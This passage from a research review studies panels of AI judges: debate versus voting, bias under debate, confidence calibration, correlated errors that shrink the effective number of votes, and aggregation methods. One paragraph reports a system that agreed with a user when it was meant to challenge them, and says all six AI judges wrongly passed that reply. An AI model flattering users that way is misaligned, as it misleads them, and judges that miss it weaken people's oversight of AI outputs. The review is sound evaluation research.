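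Debate was more accurate than a vote based on the judges' first answers in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six and equal in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, improved with debate on all six datasets. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges recognise answers that follow instructions. But the average gain across all 22 comparisons was 0.3 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning problems.

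The average gain was 1.2 points on the four datasets built specifically to test judges. Most of the individual differences are small compared with their margins of error. A ten-round debate also needs ten times as many answers as a vote. Hu and colleagues needed fewer answers when they stopped the debate once the number of correct judges had stabilized, which happened after two to eight rounds. Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point.

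Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats voting under certain conditions. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues' result that debate leaves average belief unchanged, but the two proofs start from different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that each question fits its correct interpretation better than any other, and that at least one judge starts with sound reasoning. Other judges who read that reasoning then move towards the right answer. In Choi and colleagues' model, nothing favours the right answer. Hu and colleagues also assume that the judges' replies are independent once the interpretation is fixed, which is doubtful when judges have read one another's replies.

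Regardless of its effect on accuracy, debate removed most of the information in the size of the majority. On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges initially varied widely, but after two rounds it was usually either zero or seven, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong. An evaluator deciding which verdicts to double-check would learn more from how the judges split before the debate.

### When debate makes judges less stable

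In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether debate amplifies biases that judges already have. A judge scored two answers and explained its reasons. A critic then criticised this assessment and gave its own scores, and the judge could revise. The researchers ran each debate with and without a change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers.

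The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in both versions on MT-Bench, a set of answers to questions in eight categories. The critic was another copy of DeepSeek-V3.

| Change | Judge alone | After one round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 82% | 72% |
| Lengthening one answer | 75% | 69% |
| Claiming that most people prefer one answer | 75% | 72% |
| Asking the judge to reason first | 88% | 76% |

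Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of judge and critic, and further rounds did not restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure counts any change of verdict, including a random one. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so a debate might change the verdict in one version and not in the other for reasons unrelated to bias. Running identical debates twice would show how much of the fall comes from random changes.

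The effect of exchange depended on the critic. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 79% of the time when it judged alone and 67% after one round with a copy of itself. With a critic modified so that answer order couldn't affect it, the figure was 82%, rising to 83% after three rounds. So exchange can also reduce a bias if at least one judge lacks it.

Ma and colleagues also tried a less interactive design, in which several judges worked separately and only a final judge read the others' assessments. Overall, consistency stayed within about 2 points of a single judge's. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79% to 85% when it read four assessments and wrote its own conclusion.

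### People in the same experiment

Carro and colleagues also gave their task to 507 people. About half already held the false general belief, so the participants disagreed without being prompted to. In the group that read a debate and answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028).

The researchers then sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their votes, though the members had never actually voted together. The plain vote was right for 62.5% of groups, and the vote weighted by confidence was right for 65.3%. Both were significantly better than the same groups' votes before the debate. The weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the plain vote, so this is weak evidence that weighting by confidence helps.

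People in other groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. As in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, contact with others made people more confident but not noticeably more accurate.

Still, people's confidence helped indicate whether they were right. After reading a debate, people who answered alone or before deliberating were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

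The AI judges' confidence was much less informative. In some groups, one person deliberated with two AI judges, one with the true belief and one with the false belief. The AI judges' average confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, but their accuracy ranged from 22% to 33% for those with the false belief and from 84% to 99% for those with the true belief.

In the panels made up entirely of AI judges, average confidence was slightly lower, at about 80 to 85, and it mostly reflected the assigned belief. Judges were 10 points more confident in answers that matched the belief, after accounting for whether the answer was right, but only 3.5 points more confident when the answer was right. Judges assigned the false belief were therefore more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

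After deliberation, confidence no longer helped separate right from wrong answers in same-model panels (AUROC 0.44 with three judges and 0.48 with seven). In mixed panels, the AUROC was slightly better than chance, at 0.59 and 0.61. The assigned beliefs probably made confidence look worse than it would in ordinary grading, since they were designed to make judges confident in false claims. But a judge with a strong bias of its own could behave similarly.

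### Did the judges see one another's confidence?

The published prompts do not show whether the judges in Carro and colleagues' study saw one another's confidence. In the first round of deliberation, each judge gives its answer, its confidence from 0 to 100 and the points it wants to raise. In the second, each judge receives a transcript that the prompt describes as the other judges' arguments, but the published version has only a placeholder where the transcript would go. The researchers write that the judges shared key points but do not mention sharing numbers.

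The judges saw, at most, the confidence scores from the first round, because the second round asks only for replies and unresolved issues. The study did not compare panels that saw these scores with panels that didn't, so it can't measure how seeing them affects deliberation. Its evidence on graded confidence comes from the weighted votes, in which the judges did not communicate.

The closest experiment on exchanging only numbers is *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026). Judges rated short passages and saw neighbouring judges' scores without written reasons. This removes the influence of arguments, which complicates most of the other studies. But the judges shared quality scores, not confidence. The passages also had no reference scores, so the experiment can show whether judges agree but not whether they become more accurate.

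No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned interacting AI judges to share either verdicts or graded confidence and then measured their accuracy. Wu and colleagues varied whether models could see one another's confidence, but those models were solving logic puzzles. Carro and colleagues' procedure already collects answers and confidence before the judges meet, so it could provide the missing test if the researchers simply showed the confidence scores to half of the panels. The judges would also need to hold their own beliefs instead of assigned ones, so that their confidence reflected what they knew.

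## Measurements of shared errors among AI judges

Suppose three judges start from even odds and each gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being correct. If each judge has separate evidence, log-odds pooling multiplies their three odds of 4 to get 64, or a probability of 0.985. If all three rely on the same evidence, the probability is still 0.8. An evaluator who sees only the judges' three numbers can't tell which result is right.

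A majority vote passes the answer in both cases, but the difference matters to an evaluator who uses the pooled probability to decide which verdicts to accept without checking. About one such answer in 65 is wrong at 0.985, and one in five is wrong at 0.8.

### The effective number of votes

A short calculation shows how much information a panel loses when its judges share errors. Let each of k judges have an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

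Var(average) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or 2.56.

The formula works for any kind of error. A verdict's error is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right, while the error in graded confidence is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Each format has its own error correlation, ρ, and a lower ρ doesn't make a format better. Suppose the judges' evidence is normally distributed and they convert it to verdicts by splitting it at the midpoint. A correlation of 0.58 in the evidence then becomes 0.39 in the verdicts. By the formula, nine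 judges would count as 1.6 independent votes using their evidence and 2.2 using their verdicts, even though the verdicts add no information to the evidence.

The effective number of judges, n, can also be used to pool probabilities when the judges' evidence overlaps. If that evidence is normally distributed, equally strong and equally correlated among answers with the same true label, the right method is to add the judges' log-odds and divide the sum by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. When every judge reports 0.8, the pooled odds are 4 to the power of n. Nine independent judges would give odds of 262,144 to 1, but with ρ at 0.391 the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. The factor of 0.65 that Elahi and colleagues fitted for pairs of models would correspond to a ρ of 0.54, although their factor also corrected for overconfidence.

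Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of votes doesn't predict how often a majority is right. Five judges that are each wrong on 20% of items are worth one vote if they are all wrong on the same items. If three are wrong together on one set of items and the other two on a different set, the average correlation falls to 0.25 and the panel is worth 2.5 votes. The majority is wrong on 20% of items in both cases.

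### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli measured the overlap in errors among nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges worked on four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. For these three datasets, the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. In RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two answers.

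Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the panel's judges, at the same rates but independently, to see how well the panel would have done without shared errors.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
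| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and roughly tied with it on MNLI. Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge, and it varied by dataset, so an evaluator without labelled examples couldn't have known which judge to use. Picking the highest of nine scores also slightly overstates the best judge's performance.

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Every judge was wrong on 51 items. Kohli's counts imply that the judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between two wrong labels on the other 22, where their disagreement gave some warning of an error.

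Some of the 51 are debatable. People disagreed a lot about most of them, and on average 35% chose the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness made almost no difference.

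### Whether better weighting can help

Kohli also tried weighting the votes, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A method based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

One of these tests was very weak. It weighted each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy, which ranged from 64% to 72% on MNLI. With weights this similar, four judges could not outvote five, so the weights could only break ties. On the two datasets with only two labels, where ties were impossible, the weighted vote scored exactly the same as the plain vote.

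Kohli argues that if a panel's votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, no weighting scheme can raise that to three, and extends this to soft voting, which combines graded confidence. The study did not test soft voting, because its judges gave only labels. The argument is also doubtful, because giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, so the votes contained more information than the majority vote used. Graded confidence could add information even when verdicts overlap, since judges that all pass the same wrong answers may still be less sure of them than of correct ones.

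Methods that directly model the overlap between judges have done better. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* uses a model from the physics of magnets. Each judge has its own tendency to pass an answer, and each pair of judges has a coupling, which is positive if they pass the same answers more often than their separate tendencies would predict. The method estimates the tendencies and couplings from the votes, without correct labels.

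If the couplings between judges are the same for correct and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the couplings. If the couplings differ, the best rule also considers which judges agree. For example, two judges might pass correct answers independently but tend to pass the same wrong ones. A pass from both is then weaker evidence than the two passes counted separately, so the best rule subtracts something from their combined weight.

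The researchers tested the method with ten judges. The table compares the version in which couplings can differ with two votes that assume independence.

| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of comments | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than Kohli's, but Kohli did not test a model of this kind, and the tasks were different. The plain vote on summaries was close to chance, which left much room for improvement. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the Ising model would solve the problem Kohli found.

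In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model shared errors in both graded scores and votes. They assume that every judge's score reflects the true quality of an answer plus hidden factors that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. Their method looks for these shared influences in the correlations between judges' scores and treats the strongest one as quality. This goes wrong if the judges' strongest shared reaction is to something else, so the researchers suggest checking the strongest influence against a few human ratings.

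Tests of the method used panels of 11 to 20 small models. On six datasets where judges rated answers on a scale, the method reduced the average error by 5% to 33% compared with a simple average. The paper's headline figure of 26.8% comes from a comparison with a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers. The reduction on that dataset was 9% compared with the simple average.

Their baselines also allow a direct comparison of the two formats when judges share errors. On six other datasets, the researchers combined the judges' graded scores once by voting and once by averaging. Averaging was more accurate on five of the six, by 1 to 8 percentage points, and about equally accurate on the other. Part of the gain may come from ties, which are more common with voting. The scores measured quality or strength of preference, not confidence, but the result suggests that grades can still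 be useful when judges' errors overlap.

### Which judges share errors

Hossain and colleagues found that the most accurate judges had the most overlap in their errors. They compared small open models with three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel in the table combines five open models, these three frontier models and three Gemini models. The datasets are RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of preferences between chatbot replies.

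| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench 2 | Majority right | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The paper's introduction states that the mixed panel had the highest majority accuracy, but that is true only on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench 2, the three frontier judges had higher majority accuracy with far fewer effective votes. Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more varied but also more numerous.

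Shared errors can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges comparing 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes. In one category of RewardBench 2, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of simulated comparisons when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair of answers once.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found, on a much larger scale, that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

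Shared errors distort grading when a judge relies on its own answer to the question. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated that of stronger ones.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the overlap among frontier judges, because a wrong key makes every correct judge look wrong on the same item. Suppose 4% of the keys are wrong and three judges get all of those items right. If each judge also makes independent mistakes on about 4% of the other items, each will appear 92% accurate, like the frontier judges on RewardBench 2. The apparent errors of any two judges will have a correlation of 0.48, not far from the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Under the same assumption, the correlation between an accurate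 judge and one that is right 66% of the time would be about 0.1, and they measured 0.07.

That doesn't prove that 4% of the labels are wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this check for the open models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models had helped produce some of its labels.

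*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined all six problems on which four models had agreed on an answer marked wrong. In two, the models' answer was correct but written in a different form. In the other four, the models had made the same mistake for the same reason. On one of these, all four models answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536 because they had set up the acceleration in the same way.

### Judges that favour their own model family

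Choosing judges from different companies would have done very little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. On MNLI, pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different companies.

A judge's model family matters more when the judge grades outputs from that same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers written by models from the same four families. Judges from each family assessed every pairing of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

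Qwen judges supported their own model family 16 percentage points more than they supported other families, while Yi judges did not favour theirs at all. However, this comparison makes a judge from a strong family look biased simply because its family writes better answers.

Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Yi answers received 49.7% support from Yi judges and an average of 42.1% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Qwen judges favored Qwen answers by the same margin. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

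Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the family effect, although the two annotators whose labels the researchers used agreed on only two thirds of the items. Familiarity seems to explain part of the effect. On average, judges gave words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave words in other answers. When the researchers accounted for this, the estimated effect fell by 61%.

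The judges also changed their choice in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the preference. Even so, changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Two judges from one family are therefore likely to make the same mistake when they grade that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues did not ask the judges how confident they were, so it is unknown whether judges are also more confident about familiar text. If they are, weighting votes by confidence would strengthen their preference for it.

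### Does confidence reveal shared mistakes?

Graded confidence would be most useful on items that every judge gets wrong, because the votes show no disagreement there. Of Kohli's 319 unanimous verdicts, 29 were wrong. Comparing the judges' confidence in those 29 with their confidence in the other 290 would be a good test of whether judges are less sure of their shared mistakes, but Kohli did not collect confidence.

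*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides the closest measurement, and the result is discouraging. The paper examined a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, and compared its 12 most confident errors on each of seven rating tasks with three language-model judges' ratings of the same items. The judges repeated the decision model's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often they gave that answer to similar items.

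The judges repeated the decision model's errors more often than expected, by 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the task. For its most confident errors, the difference was 46 points. The mistakes with the most weight in a confidence-weighted vote were therefore the ones other judges were most likely to share. However, these confidence levels were the decision model's, and the language-model judges may have been less certain when they repeated its mistakes.

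Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem with measuring a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer. Students in a graduate course had models answer difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, and in 48% of those cases its most common answer was wrong. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models also tended to pick the same wrong answers. A model can repeat a mistake while stating some doubt about it, so these results don't rule out a benefit from asking models for their confidence.

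Grading on a finer scale does not by itself make judges more independent. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and measured each model's error by subtracting a human rating from its rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Nine judges with errors this correlated would be only as informative as 1.4 independent judges. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because any mistake in a human rating shifts every model's error by the same amount.

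In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026), six frontier judges scored debate replies from 0 to 1 on four criteria. On three of the criteria, their scores mostly correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.91, but the scores did not match the official human labels well. In one debate, a system was supposed to challenge a user who argued that the Earth is round, but it agreed instead. Human annotators marked the reply as failing all four criteria, while all six judges marked it as meeting them. A baseline that marked every reply as meeting every criterion scored higher overall than any of the judges.

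New evidence can help where confidence does not. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models check short factual claims without sources. Some were true claims with a number or a name changed. Excluding changes that GPT-4o also missed, 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number were accepted by all three judges, compared with the 5.1% expected if the judges had erred independently. For wrong names, the observed rate was 3.1% and the expected rate was 0.2%. An evaluator who double-checks only split votes would miss all of these shared errors.

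When the same judges could read a trusted source, they no longer accepted any of these false claims unanimously. Using larger models instead of sources did not help. On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21, while the small models accepted 10. But sources made the small judges worse at spotting claims that contradicted themselves. A majority accepted 1.3% of these claims when the judges had no source and 13.8% when they had one, perhaps because they concentrated on comparing the claim with the source.

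### Whether exchange makes errors more alike

Exchanging responses can make judges' errors overlap even more. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using debates among three copies of the same small model and repeating the experiment with three different models. The copies answered questions rather than grading answers. In a control condition, they answered again the same number of times without seeing one another's responses.

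On questions where the copies initially disagreed, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they had no contact. The correlation between copies was 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without it.

Judges that combined all their evidence perfectly would also reach the same answer and be right or wrong together, so a low number of effective votes after debate doesn't prove that the debate did harm. It matters more whether that answer beats a vote taken before the debate. After three rounds, it was about one percentage point more accurate for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of.

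But as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, debate hid the original disagreement. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the control condition. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the copies settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), researchers classified 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the main problem was that models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up during the debate, but the method for choosing the final answer did not select it.

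Debate may make confidence less informative. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having each model correct its own answers alone. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed 83.5% of the time after debate and 73.0% after self-correction. Debate also made the models' confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

An evaluator who pools probabilities reported after an exchange should therefore give them much less combined weight than probabilities reported privately. If three judges each report 0.8 after a debate that leaves them worth 1.05 independent votes, the pooled probability is about 0.81, compared with 0.985 for three independent judges. The 0.81 figure assumes that the judges' probabilities overlap as much as their answers do.

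Judges' errors might overlap less when they exchange only numbers than when they exchange arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed one of the models only another copy's answer, its log-odds moved by 0.59 towards that answer, compared with 1.31 when they showed it the reasoning without the final answer. But their debates did not include graded confidence, so the results don't show whether sharing probabilities makes errors more alike than sharing verdicts. The effect may also be weaker in panels of different models, which sometimes became more accurate through deliberation in Carro and colleagues' experiment.
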